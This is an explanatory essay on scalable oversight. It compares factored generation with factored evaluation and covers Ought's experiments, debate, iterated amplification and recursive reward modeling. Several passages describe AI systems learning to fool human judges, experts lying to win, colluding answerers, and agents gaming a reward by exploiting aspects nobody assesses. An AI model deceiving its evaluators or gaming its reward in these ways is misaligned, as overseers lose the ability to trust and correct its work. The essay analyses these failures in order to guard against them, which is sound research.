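# Factored generation and factored evaluation: dividing the making of an answer versus dividing its checking

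## Judging work that is too large or too expert to check

The people who train an AI system have to indicate which of its outputs are good, but for some kinds of work they cannot tell. Factored cognition is one solution proposed in AI safety. It divides a hard thinking task into small pieces and gives each to a worker who sees little of the rest. The pieces can be used to produce an answer (factored generation) or to check an existing one (factored evaluation). Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, began experiments on the idea with human participants in 2018 and named the two uses.

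### Training on approval

For some tasks, a programmer can write down what counts as success. In Go, for example, a program either wins or loses. Most of what people want from an assistant has no such rule, so developers train on human judgment instead. People say which of the model's outputs they prefer, and the training algorithm makes outputs like those more probable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a common version in which developers ask people many questions about what is better or worse, fit a model to the answers, and then optimize the AI system to do well according to that model.

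A system that learns this way learns to do whatever earns approval, which coincides with good work only as long as the judge can recognize good work. Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how convincing the answers sound. A week's careful calculation and a fluent guess written in ten minutes will look much the same to the customer. The guess may even be more convincing, because its author can pick whatever sounds best, while the careful physicist has to report what the calculation gave. Some physicists would do the calculation anyway, out of pride or concern for the customer, but the payment does nothing to encourage them. In training an AI system, the judge's approval takes the place of the payment, and the algorithm optimizes for it.

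This can go wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Researchers at OpenAI saw a small example in a 3D simulator, where an agent learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human judge. A second camera angle would have exposed the error, but a layperson judging an answer in physics may have no comparable way to check it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make the general point in *AI safety via debate* that asking humans to judge behavior during training can fail when the task is too complicated for them to judge directly.

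Work can be too large to check when a judge could follow any single page but does not have time to read all ten thousand. It can also be too expert for the judge to follow even one page. In one of Irving and Askell's examples, a judge may need detailed knowledge of both medicine and law to decide whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that the AI safety organization FAR.AI published, describes a report whose readers understand neither the science nor its implications, so they can hardly give feedback that would improve the report or even make sure that it is correct.

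In a talk in June 2019, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, used the more everyday example of whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One adviser says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because the surgery pays for itself over ten years. The answers look equally good. Stuhlmüller supposes that the advisers care only about the score the customer gives them. Waiting for results often doesn't help the customer judge the advice, since for a question such as which causes to support, the outcome may take ten years or longer to arrive and still need interpreting. Checking the reasoning is also hard, because the customer went to experts for knowledge he or she lacks.

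People often delegate to experts and mostly get by, because they trust the expert, have someone on their own side who can follow the explanation, or see results soon enough to act on them. The supervision problem arises when none of these is available. Economists have written a great deal about hiring agents who know more than their employer, but they usually assume that the employer will eventually learn at least part of the truth or can pay to learn it.

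### Splitting the work into a tree

A judge who cannot assess a large question can often assess smaller ones. Someone who is wondering about eye surgery and cannot tell which adviser is right can still easily tell which of two replies better answers "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?", because they can read the ten posts. The factors in the most recent clinical trial are about as easy to check. The question of what to decide, given how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, is harder, but it becomes manageable once the easier questions are answered. Stuhlmüller proposes working upward in this way, from questions a judge can evaluate directly to questions the judge can evaluate only with the help of earlier answers.

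The result is a tree. The root question, the one somebody wants answered, is at the top. Its subquestions are below it and may have subquestions of their own. A question that nobody splits further is a leaf. The depth of the tree is the number of levels below the root, so a root alone has depth 0. Ought (2020) counted depth this way in its trees, which were made of arguments rather than questions.

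If every question splits into *b* subquestions, a tree of depth *d* has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. With three subquestions each time, that makes 243 leaves at depth 5 and 59,049 at depth 10. Whether anyone can work through the whole tree therefore depends on how many levels of splitting it takes to reach easy questions.

Each worker in the tree has limited context and sees only the question at hand, the answers to its subquestions, and perhaps a short extract from a document. Ought (2018) wrote of "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people who do not know the big picture can supervise. The restriction is deliberate, because if any worker had to understand the entire problem, the method would be useless for problems that no supervisor understands. Limited context also forces workers to write down their reasoning, since anything that one worker knows and another needs must be passed on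 in a written question or answer.

In all the experiments on checking, two of the roles are called the expert and the judge. The expert supplies answers. The judge, who knows less than the expert or sees less of the material, decides which answer is better or whether a single step is correct. Either can be a person or a model.

Much thinking does not obviously divide into short, isolated tasks. A student who solves a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook has usually solved many easier ones first, and has learned concepts from them that would be hard to write down for someone with only fifteen minutes to work on the problem. Someone stuck on a puzzle sometimes gives up and sees the answer the next morning. Whether a large enough tree of short tasks can replace that kind of thinking is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between subjects.

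Factored cognition is also not a training method by itself. Three training proposals (iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling) rely on dividing the work in some way, and add a way to turn the results into a training signal.

### Ought and its human participants

Ought, a small organization, wanted to make AI as useful for open-ended questions, such as which policies would curb climate change or what career to pursue, as it already was for tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. In July 2018 it reported a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and two prototype programs for question-and-answer trees. Its only experiments so far had been informal ones with a single user. Over the following months its staff extended one of the programs, Mosaic, so that several people could take part in the same experiment. By October 2019 more than 60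 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week.

These participants stood in for machines. Ought wanted models to eventually write the subquestions, supply the expert answers and evaluate them, but in October 2019 it considered machine learning systems not yet capable of open-ended reasoning. Irving and Askell had made the general case for using people in place of models in February of that year. They compared this approach to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in research on human-computer interaction, in which a person plays the part of the computer, except that here everyone involved would know. They argued that much of the uncertainty about training on human judgment is about the humans, including how well they judge, which biases mislead them and whether practice helps. Experimenters can study these questions without waiting for better models.

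Such experiments are also relevant to machines, because rules that let a layperson get honest work from an expert who cares only about the fee might work for training a model too. If nobody can find such rules for human experts, there is little reason to expect them to work for models that know more than any human.

Real experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so Ought created the difference in knowledge artificially. Some participants became experts on a long text by reading it, while the judge never saw all of it. In Stuhlmüller's demonstration, the text was a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The root question was whether the project could have worked. One answer was that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not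 opposed it. Both are plausible to somebody who has never heard of the project. In the experiments of October 2019, the texts were music reviews, and a judge could read at most 650 characters.

Limiting how much a judge can read is a reasonable way to imitate work that is too large to check. It is a weaker imitation of work that is too expert, because a judge can at least understand every sentence in 650 characters of a music review, while a layperson cannot do the same with a page of quantum mechanics. Success under a reading limit would therefore not show whether judges can check work beyond their expertise, which is the harder case.

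Human experts also differ from models. Irving and Askell worry that "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie, could let honesty win for reasons that would not apply to an AI. They also suspect that most specialists have only practised trying to tell the truth, so a human liar may be a much weaker opponent than a model trained with rewards for persuading judges. Language models can now fill every role in such experiments, which removes the shortage of participants, but the gap between judge and expert is usually still artificial.

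### How the terms changed

In 2018, "factored cognition" meant dividing the work of producing an answer. Ought's July 2018 update describes a project to find out whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the cognitive work and giving the pieces to agents who do not know the big picture. The description does not cover checking an answer that came from somewhere else.

In March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments stopped assembling answers from parts and began using subquestions to judge which of two finished answers was better. In October 2019, Ought named the earlier work factored generation and the newer work factored evaluation, and kept factored cognition as the umbrella term for both. Ought's later introduction, *Factored Cognition*, uses the term in this broad sense, to mean breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent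 ones. A 2018 text that reports on "factored cognition" is therefore usually about generation, and its findings may not apply to evaluation.

### Making or checking

Ought made the switch for several reasons, including its expectation that evaluating a solution is often easier than producing one. That leaves open whether it is easier to divide the making of an answer or the checking of one, which experiments can test.

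Irving and Askell list what a useful experiment on debate needs, and most of the list applies here. The experimenters must know the right answer independently so that they can score the result. Some wrong answer must be plausible, since otherwise the honest side wins for uninteresting reasons. The experts must know more than the judge, and the complete argument must be too long for one side to write out. Finally, the judge needs some facts to check, so a coin flip that only the debaters have seen would not be a useful topic.

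To support factored generation, an experiment would have to show that workers with limited context can together reach correct answers that none of them could reach alone, using a tree small enough to finish. For factored evaluation, Ought required the judge to pick the honest answer consistently, even when the malicious expert is very strong or has many advantages. A good average against experts who made little effort to deceive would be weak evidence, because a model in training can keep trying until it finds lies that fool the judge.

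Comparing factored generation with factored evaluation is harder than testing either alone. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a worker who guesses at an open question is almost never right, so their raw success rates can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give both methods the same questions, context limit and amount of labor, and measure each against what similar people manage without dividing the work. Factoring matters most for questions to which nobody knows the answer, but experimenters can score results only when somebody does. *Empirical Progress on Debate* also raises this difficulty, and I know of no way around it.

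## Dividing the production of an answer and dividing its evaluation

Factored generation and factored evaluation both break one large question into a tree of smaller ones, and they can sound nearly the same when described in prose. Pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps a program or a group of people would follow, shows the difference more clearly.

### Two procedures

Factored generation starts from a question Q and nothing else:

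```
generate(Q):
    if a worker can answer Q directly, return that answer
    split Q into subquestions Q1, ..., Qk
    for each subquestion Qi:
        Ri = generate(Qi)
    combine R1, ..., Rk into an answer to Q and return it
```

Factored evaluation starts with a question and two finished answers from two experts. In Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of Stuhlmüller's 2019 talk, a judge who cannot tell which answer is better asks a subquestion, and both experts reply. If the replies differ, a new judge, who sees only the subquestion and the two replies, chooses between them in the same way. Eventually a judge can choose without asking a subquestion, and the results pass back up to the first judge.

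```
evaluate(Q, A, B):
    if a judge can choose between A and B directly, return the choice
    repeat until the judge is ready to choose:
        the judge asks a subquestion S
        the experts reply with A' and B'
        if A' and B' agree, R = A'
        otherwise, R = evaluate(S, A', B')
        the judge adds R to what he or she knows
    return the judge's choice between A and B
```

Factored generation returns an open answer, which can be a number, a list or a long report. Factored evaluation returns one of the two answers it was given, so its result can be no better than the better of the two. Ought illustrates this with a grammar exercise. A participant in factored generation might get the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to return a list. In factored evaluation, the participant would instead say whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to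 that question. Suppose the sentence is "The dog slept on the mat." The right list is "dog, mat", and generation fails if it returns anything else. The judge only has to notice that "cat" is not in the sentence to choose "dog" correctly, although "dog" is still a wrong answer to the original question.

*Evaluate* works the same way wherever the candidates come from. An expert may have worked on one for a month, guessed it, or copied it from a neural network that nobody understands. Ought suggests thinking of the two candidates as samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the model's reward. *Generate* has no comparable place for a finished answer to Q. If an expert can already answer Q, the procedure stops at its first line without dividing anything. Rohin Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter summary of Ought's work that factored evaluation can use existing experts' answers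 directly, but factored generation cannot.

The two procedures also fail in different ways. Generation fails when a worker misreads a leaf, the split leaves out something important, or somebody combines correct parts badly, all of which can be honest mistakes. Evaluation fails when the judge picks the worse answer, and in Ought's experiments one of the experts is assigned to make that happen.

### Eight receipts

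Suppose somebody comes home from a trip with eight receipts, for $38, $61, $47, $54, $29, $83, $66 and $34, and wants to know the total.

With factored generation, four workers each add two receipts and get 99, 101, 112 and 100. Two more workers add those results in pairs and get 200 and 212. A last worker adds these and gets 412. The tree covers all eight receipts in seven additions, and no worker sees more than two numbers.

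With factored evaluation, one expert claims that the total is 412 and another claims 421. The judge has not seen the receipts. He or she asks both experts for the total of each half, finds the half on which they differ, asks for the total of each half of that, and so on:

| Receipts | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 412 | 421 |
| First to fourth | 200 | 200 |
| Fifth to eighth | 212 | 221 |
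| Fifth and sixth | 112 | 121 |
| Seventh and eighth | 100 | 100 |
| Fifth | 29 | 29 |
| Sixth | 83 | 92 |

The judge now reads the sixth receipt. It is for $83, so the first expert wins.

The judge has read one receipt instead of eight, but saves only one addition. At each of the three levels, the judge should check that each expert's two subtotals add up to the number above them, which takes six additions in total, against seven for doing the whole sum. The advantage grows with the number of receipts. With 1,024 receipts, the judge would need ten rounds of questions and twenty additions, and would still read only one receipt.

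Computer scientists developed the same kind of search for customers who pay others to run programs too large for their own machines. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) shows that a customer who hires several servers can determine the correct result as long as at least one is honest, in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically. A prototype, Quin, did this for Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a referee takes two disputing parties through a binary search to a single step of the computation. The parties agree on the machine's state before that step but not after it, so the referee runs that step to see who is right. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to assessing the quality of machine learning models whose inner workings the judge cannot see.

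*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) proves that the method does not depend on addition and works for any yes/no question with a suitable structure. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers questions of one kind, and EXP^NP is a class of extremely hard questions. Suppose two black boxes disagree about a question *y*, and one of them is always right, but nobody knows which. Suppose also that a fast recipe can answer *y* correctly if it gets correct answers to some shorter questions. The method runs this recipe twice, once with each box answering the shorter questions.

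If both runs give the same result, that result must be correct, because one run used only the honest box. The box whose answer to *y* contradicts this result is the dishonest one. If the runs give different results, the boxes must have answered some shorter question differently. The first such question becomes the new *y*, and the process starts again. It must eventually end because each new *y* is shorter than the last.

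The recipe in this proof does the same job as splitting and combining in *generate*, so whoever follows a disagreement down a tree needs to know how to divide the question and put the parts back together, just as in factored generation. But the judge avoids working through the branches on which the experts agree.

### What the search depends on

The receipts are an easy case because both experts commit to an exact answer, the honest expert knows every subtotal, and the subtotals have to add up. Any of these conditions can fail for other questions.

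Without commitment, the second expert could wait until the judge reaches the sixth receipt and then say, "It is 83 after all, so I must have made my mistake in the first half." The judge would have to start again, and the expert could do the same next time. An expert who claims only that the total is "somewhere over 400" gives the judge nothing specific to check.

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) prevents such changes with hashes, short fingerprints of data. It is practically impossible to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Each party cuts the record of its computation into blocks and fingerprints each block, then fingerprints pairs of fingerprints until only one is left. It hands over this last fingerprint before the customer asks any questions. If it later changes any part of its record, the fingerprints no longer match. In the receipts example,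 each expert would only need to write down all the subtotals in advance.

The honest expert also has to know the parts of the answer, not just the whole. Suppose the first expert never saw the receipts and got the figure of $412 from a bank statement. The answer is right, but the expert cannot say what the last four receipts come to. Hirahara's proof rules this out by definition, since its honest box answers every question correctly. Real experts often know an answer without knowing its parts. An experienced surgeon may be right that a patient should not have an operation but find it hard to give reasons that break into separate pieces. In a long argument, an honest expert may even know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step.

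Kong and colleagues guarantee that a fully honest party always wins, but this does not settle who wins when both parties are dishonest. If both experts claim 421, there is no dispute and the judge never looks at a receipt. To discourage such collusion, Kong and colleagues pay the winner of a dispute at least twice what it would get for agreeing, so each of two colluding parties would gain by telling the truth and exposing the other. When both respond rationally to these payments, the customer only has to check that their answers match. This works only if the parties cannot make binding promises to share the money afterwards. It also assumes that each could find the truth by doing the work, whereas two samples from the same language model might contain the same mistake because the model lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

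The requirement that subtotals add up is probably the hardest to apply to ordinary questions. If the second expert conceded every subtotal and still insisted on 421, the judge could add 200 and 212 and see the error. But two advisers on eye surgery could agree about the cost, the risk of complications and every other factor, and still disagree about whether to recommend the operation. They would disagree about how to weigh the factors, which arithmetic can't settle. The judge can make the weighing a separate subquestion, but it may be nearly as hard as the original question.

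Finally, the search has to end in something the judge can check and the experts cannot fake, which here is a receipt. In Ought's reading experiments, it was a quotation from the text, and the rules forbade both experts from lying about a quotation or its position.

### Cases near the boundary

One way of judging that does not fit neatly under either procedure is to do the work again. A judge could add up all eight receipts, get 412 and reject the answer of 421. The result is a verdict, but nearly all the work goes into producing a second total to compare with the first. If a tree of workers does the adding, this is factored generation used for evaluation. Kong and colleagues describe two earlier schemes for outsourced computation in which the customer occasionally reruns the entire program. This may keep contractors honest, but the customer must be able to do the whole job alone, so it does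 not help with work that is too large or too expert for the customer to check.

Redoing work is one way to evaluate it, but people also judge some work that they could not do themselves. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, cites film critics, who assess cinematography without operating cameras, and wine critics, who rate vintages they could not make. It proposes a framework for when evaluators need experience producing the work to judge it competently.

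A critique is harder to classify, because somebody has to write it. Writing "the sixth receipt is for 83, not 92" is production, even if its only use is to help a judge. Several strategies in Ought's experiments involved much more writing. In one, the experts wrote a complete hierarchical argument for each answer before any checking began. In another, the judge always asked the experts what procedure to use to decide between the two answers, then carried it out.

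Factored generation can be told apart from factored evaluation by looking at which part of the work the participants with limited context do. In Ought's 2020 experiment on claim trees, one expert wrote a claim about a film review, along with supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second expert collected quotations to rebut them. Both experts had read the whole review, while each judge saw a single step of the argument. The experts produced nearly all of the text, but the experiment was factored evaluation because only the judging was divided among people who could not see the whole. If many workers had each read one paragraph and contributed a sentence to a joint critique, writing the critique would have been factored generation inside a larger procedure for evaluation.

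Judges also sometimes compare summaries because the answers are too long to read. Suppose two experts submit 300-page reports and a judge reads a one-page summary of each. The judge's verdict applies to the reports only if the summaries are accurate, and an expert summarizing their own report has an incentive to leave out its worst mistake. Factored evaluation can allow for this by letting the other expert dispute the summary, so that "Is this an accurate summary of chapter 4?" becomes a subquestion like any other. A subtotal works well as a summary of several receipts because anyone can check it against them, but a prose summary can't be checked against its chapter as exactly.

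The last question is whether a judge should compare two answers or score one. The definition of *evaluate* above uses a comparison, but in Ought's claim trees, judges stated how likely each step was to be valid, from 0% to 100%, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. This is still factored evaluation, since small judgments about an existing answer combine into a verdict on the whole. But scoring needs a threshold for passing, and Ought's results changed considerably with the threshold and with how several judges' numbers were merged. The share of passing claims that were true was 90% under one setting and 60% under another. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average credence was usually above 50% even for false claims. A comparison needs no threshold, and a judge's general readiness to believe affects both answers.

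Comparison also helps the judge in the receipts example because the disagreement shows where to look. Suppose only the second expert is present and claims 421, with subtotals that all add up. The judge can divide the checking among many workers, but together they may have to read all eight receipts to find the false one. A judge who checks only one receipt, picked at random, has a one in eight chance of finding it.

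Checking a single source of answers is harder than identifying the honest one of two sources. Hirahara proves that, for any of the hardest problems in EXP^NP, a fast randomized program can identify the honest source of two, but cannot check a single source unless the complexity classes EXP^NP and NEXP are the same.

A comparison can show which answer is better, but not whether that answer is good. To find out, a judge can ask a yes/no question, such as "Is 421 the correct total?", and have one expert defend "yes" and the other "no". This turns an absolute judgment into a comparison, as long as someone is willing and able to defend the correct side.

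### Judging by answering

"Which is the better answer to Q, A or B?" is itself a question, so it can be the input to *generate*. Any procedure that answers questions in general can therefore also judge answers. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) notes the equivalent in computer science, where a program that finds solutions can also settle whether one exists, since one can run it and see whether it returns anything. For example, to find out whether a salesman can visit all his cities for at most a given cost, one can have the program find the cheapest tour and compare its cost with the limit.

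Having two candidates can even make the work easier. Workers deciding between 412 and 421 need only the last digit of each receipt. The last digits add up to 42, so the total ends in 2 and must be 412. The workers still have to look at all eight receipts, however, because they don't know which ones are in dispute.

This reduction breaks down in three situations. If workers may lie, *generate* passes a false subanswer upward, because it has no opposing expert and no procedure for settling a dispute. If the answers are very long, the question "Which is better, A or B?" may not fit into a worker's limited context, and workers would need a compact version of each answer with a way to look up the details. And if a question has many acceptable answers, generating one doesn't determine which of two others is better. Someone who has written a good essay on climate policy can't grade two different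 essays just by checking which one matches their own. Ought points out that using a demonstration of good behavior to rank other behavior requires some measure of distance. Choosing that measure is again a problem of evaluation.

### Answering by judging

Conversely, a series of verdicts can build an answer that nobody has proposed. If the total of the receipts is below 1,024, ten yes/no questions will find it. For a total of 412, the first three questions are whether it is at least 512 (no), at least 256 (yes) and at least 384 (yes). Each reply halves the remaining range until only 412 is left. Each question can go to *evaluate* with "yes" and "no" as the candidates. This method gives the judge an answer to trust, but the experts still have to know the total to defend the right replies.

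Hadzilacos describes the standard case, in which the task is to find true or false values for the *n* variables of a logical formula that make the formula true. Suppose a black box reports only whether such values exist, not what they are. A solver first asks whether the formula has a solution. If it does, the solver sets the first variable to false and asks the same question about the resulting formula. If the answer is yes, the variable stays false, and if not, it must be true. Repeating this step for each remaining variable gives a full solution after at most *n* + 1 questions.

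To approve the first value, the box has to determine whether some choice of all the later values will work. A judge of an essay would have the same difficulty with the first sentence. The judge could easily say whether it reads well, but whether it can lead to a good essay depends on everything that might follow. Sentences that each seem fine in isolation can still form a bad answer, so this reduction needs a judge who can assess how a partial answer will turn out.

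It also needs the right yes/no questions. There is a fast method for deciding whether a whole number is the product of two smaller ones, but as Hadzilacos notes, nobody knows a fast way to find those smaller numbers, and much of cryptography relies on this being hard. Knowing whether factors exist therefore doesn't help to find them. It would be enough to know whether the number has a factor between 2 and any chosen limit, because one could vary the limit and close in on a factor, as with the total of the receipts, but nobody knows a fast way to answer that question either. Bellare and Goldwasser (1991), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, show that better questions probably can't always close this gap. Under an unproven but natural assumption about complexity classes, they construct a problem whose solutions are quick to check but can't be found by any efficient series of questions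 about whether a solution exists.

A simpler method is to collect *N* candidate answers and have a judge choose the best. No one has to assess partial answers, but even a perfect judge needs at least one good candidate among the *N*. If a model gives the right answer one time in a thousand, a hundred independent attempts will include a right answer less than 10% of the time.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate. Suppose exactly one of sixteen candidates is right and the judge decides each comparison correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. In a knockout tournament, the right answer has to survive four comparisons, which it does about 66% of the time. If it is instead the first candidate and has to face the other fifteen in turn, its chance is only about 21%. The same problem arises in Hirahara's proof that a program able to identify the honest one of two sources can also find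 an honest one among many. The program repeatedly takes two sources that disagree and eliminates one, and for *m* sources the chance of error in each comparison must be at most 1/(3*m*). Hirahara can make it that small by repeating each comparison, because the errors come from the program's own random choices. Having several people judge the same pair, called ensembling, likewise reduces careless errors, but it won't help much if the wrong answer misleads most of the people who read it.

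## What amplification, debate and reward modeling each divide

Factored generation and factored evaluation handle one question at a time. To train a model, a developer needs answers or verdicts for thousands of questions, plus a rule for learning from them. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to do this: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. The methods differ in who divides the task into pieces, where the candidate answer comes from, and whether the model learns by copying answers or from rewards.

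### Learning from a divided answer

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe iterated amplification for a human expert H and a model X that answers questions. Given a question, H asks a subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. They write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for this combination of H and copies of X. X then learns to predict H's answer from the original question alone.

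At first X's answers are random and don't help H, so X learns only what H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time. In the first round, X learns to total two receipts. In the second, H asks X for the totals of two pairs and adds them, so X learns to total four. If X learns each round perfectly, it can total 1,024 receipts after ten rounds, although H never does more than one addition per question.

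Each round uses a single split, because X has already learned to answer the subquestions, so nobody works through the whole tree. Once trained, X answers in one step without splitting the question, perhaps by a method quite unlike H's. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important, because solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. If all goes well, X learns to approximate the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

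Human time is scarce, so a second model, H′, learns to write subquestions and combine the replies from records of H doing so. H′ then replaces H in producing the answers that X trains on. In the paper's tests, on five algorithmic tasks, H was a hand-written program instead of a person.

This is factored generation because nobody gives H a finished answer to judge. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, the human demonstrates how to split a task into simpler ones instead of providing the usual labels or reward function. The split need not be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do 10% better than one. But the training questions must include the kinds of subquestions H will ask, or X will have to answer kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

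### Using the same tree to give rewards

An example in the same paper shows that amplification needs little change to become factored evaluation. A city wants to know which of two public transit designs is better. Human judgment may be far from the best possible, and it takes ten years to observe how each new transit system turns out. So H asks copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness and total cost, and to look for risks in each. These questions split again. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of users each design serves, how many passengers it can carry, and how long they wait. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then combines the replies, which requires value judgments, such as how to weigh an immediate cost against a distant one.

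If X learns to give the same answer as H, this is factored generation applied to a question that happens to be a comparison. If a model drew up both designs and the developer rewards it for the one H prefers, the subquestions, the workers and the way H combines the replies stay the same, but H now uses the tree to evaluate designs produced outside the tree.

Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation in their tests, but they suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) and train X to maximize it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) treats this version as a search through the possible answers to a question for the one that a human, with help from a model, rates highest.

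With rewards, H and the copies of X only need to tell a better answer from a worse one. That may or may not be much easier in practice than producing a good answer, but there is a reason to prefer rewards even if it isn't.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A model that can't copy its teacher exactly has to fall short in some way, and a demonstration doesn't show which way is worst. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly.

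The person would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never stacks them slowly, so a robot that does so matches the person's behavior 0% of the time, while a robot that fails on every attempt matches it 5% of the time. By this measure, the best imitation is to always fail. Several other natural measures, such as how hard it is to tell the robot's behavior from the person's, also rank the useless robot higher. Someone who rated the two robots' attempts would easily prefer the slow one.

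Answers in words raise the same problem. Suppose a teacher writes a subtle ten-page analysis and a model can't reproduce it. One imperfect copy might be plainly written and reach the right conclusion, while another might keep most of the teacher's phrases and reach the wrong one. The teacher's text alone doesn't determine which copy should score higher, but a judge who reads both can decide.

In amplification, the model X is trained to imitate a human, H, who can consult several copies of X, so X is always imitating something better than itself. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than this combination. The gap does little harm as long as X can nearly catch up in each round. But if H and the copies eventually produce answers that X lacks the capacity to reproduce, how X's answers fall short matters a great deal.

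The case for imitation is that a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't do, whereas a model that maximizes approval may learn to fool the judge. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that with perfect imitation, repeating amplification forever would also lead to a known result. This is a massive tree of humans consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can at least reason about whether such a tree would be safe by considering the people in it and their instructions. However, Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

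Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Their analysis gives some support for preferring imitation where it works. But the block-stacking robot shows the danger of relying on the safety of a perfect copy when the actual copy is imperfect. *Against mimicry* accepts maximizing a rater's score as a sensible fallback, but expresses hope of avoiding some of its problems.

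### Helpers that evaluate the next agent

Recursive reward modeling uses rewards from the start. It builds on ordinary reward modeling, which fits a reward model to people's judgments and trains an agent to score well on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes repeating this for tasks whose results the user can't evaluate alone. The user first trains an agent, A<sub>1</sub>, on a task simple enough to judge directly. A<sub>1</sub> then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A<sub>2</sub>. In general, A<sub>*k*−1</sub> helps the user train A<sub>*k*</sub>.

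In one example of reward modeling, a user trains an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading an entire novel each time the agent needs feedback would be slow and expensive, so the user gets help from a second agent that summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user can train this helper through reward modeling too, then combine its reports into an overall rating of the novel.

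The writing agent supplies the candidate, and the user decides how to divide its evaluation. The helper still has to produce some material, such as a plot summary, and the user has to be able to judge whether it is accurate. Leike and colleagues see their scheme as an instance of iterated amplification in which reward modeling replaces supervised learning. In both schemes, a person coordinates models that learned from the same person on simpler tasks.

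Leike and colleagues stress that the division must cover every aspect of the work, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If none of the novelist's helpers checks for originality, the agent could earn an excellent rating by copying the plot of a successful book and changing the names. An omission does less harm when X is trained by imitation. If H forgets to ask about noise when comparing transit designs, X learns a worse comparison, but its training doesn't reward it for finding the noisiest design that H would still approve.

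Leike and colleagues hope that agents can help here as well. One agent could propose a list of aspects to evaluate, and another could look for missing ones. But even a complete list may not be enough to evaluate a novel. If the plot suits a comedy and the prose suits a tragedy, two helpers who each see only one of them could both approve. Somebody has to check whether the parts fit together, which is harder to delegate to a worker who sees only one part.

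Leike and colleagues also leave open whether errors accumulate. A helper that overlooks a certain kind of mistake may teach the next agent to make it, and that agent may later become a helper itself. They suggest using several agents together or training agents to look specifically for such mistakes, but they do not claim to know this would be enough.

### Two opponents and one judge

In debate, the models choose which part of the question to examine. In the game Irving and colleagues define, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads everything and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents train to win as often as possible. After training, a user can ask an agent for its answer and skip the debate.

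Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind.

A complete comparison would cover many things, such as beaches, prices and temperatures. The debate skips nearly all of them and follows a single line of argument, as the two experts in the receipts example followed their disagreement to a single receipt. The rules require each agent to stay with its line. If Alice had replied to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost because she would have been giving up on Alaska. One line of argument is good evidence about the others only if both agents chose their best available moves, since a weak debater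 may lose even with the right answer.

Letting an opponent choose the line of argument can save a lot of work. Suppose there are 1,024 destinations and the judge can compare any two of them. An amplification tree that compares them in pairs needs ten levels to find the best. A debate needs only two statements, because if Alice names any destination but the best, Bob can win by naming a better one. The judge in a debate also doesn't have to know what to ask. In the basic version of amplification, a lie goes undetected if the human can't think of the question that would expose it. In debate, the opponent has a reason to expose the lie. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training a second model to ask questions that reveal inconsistencies in the first model's answers.

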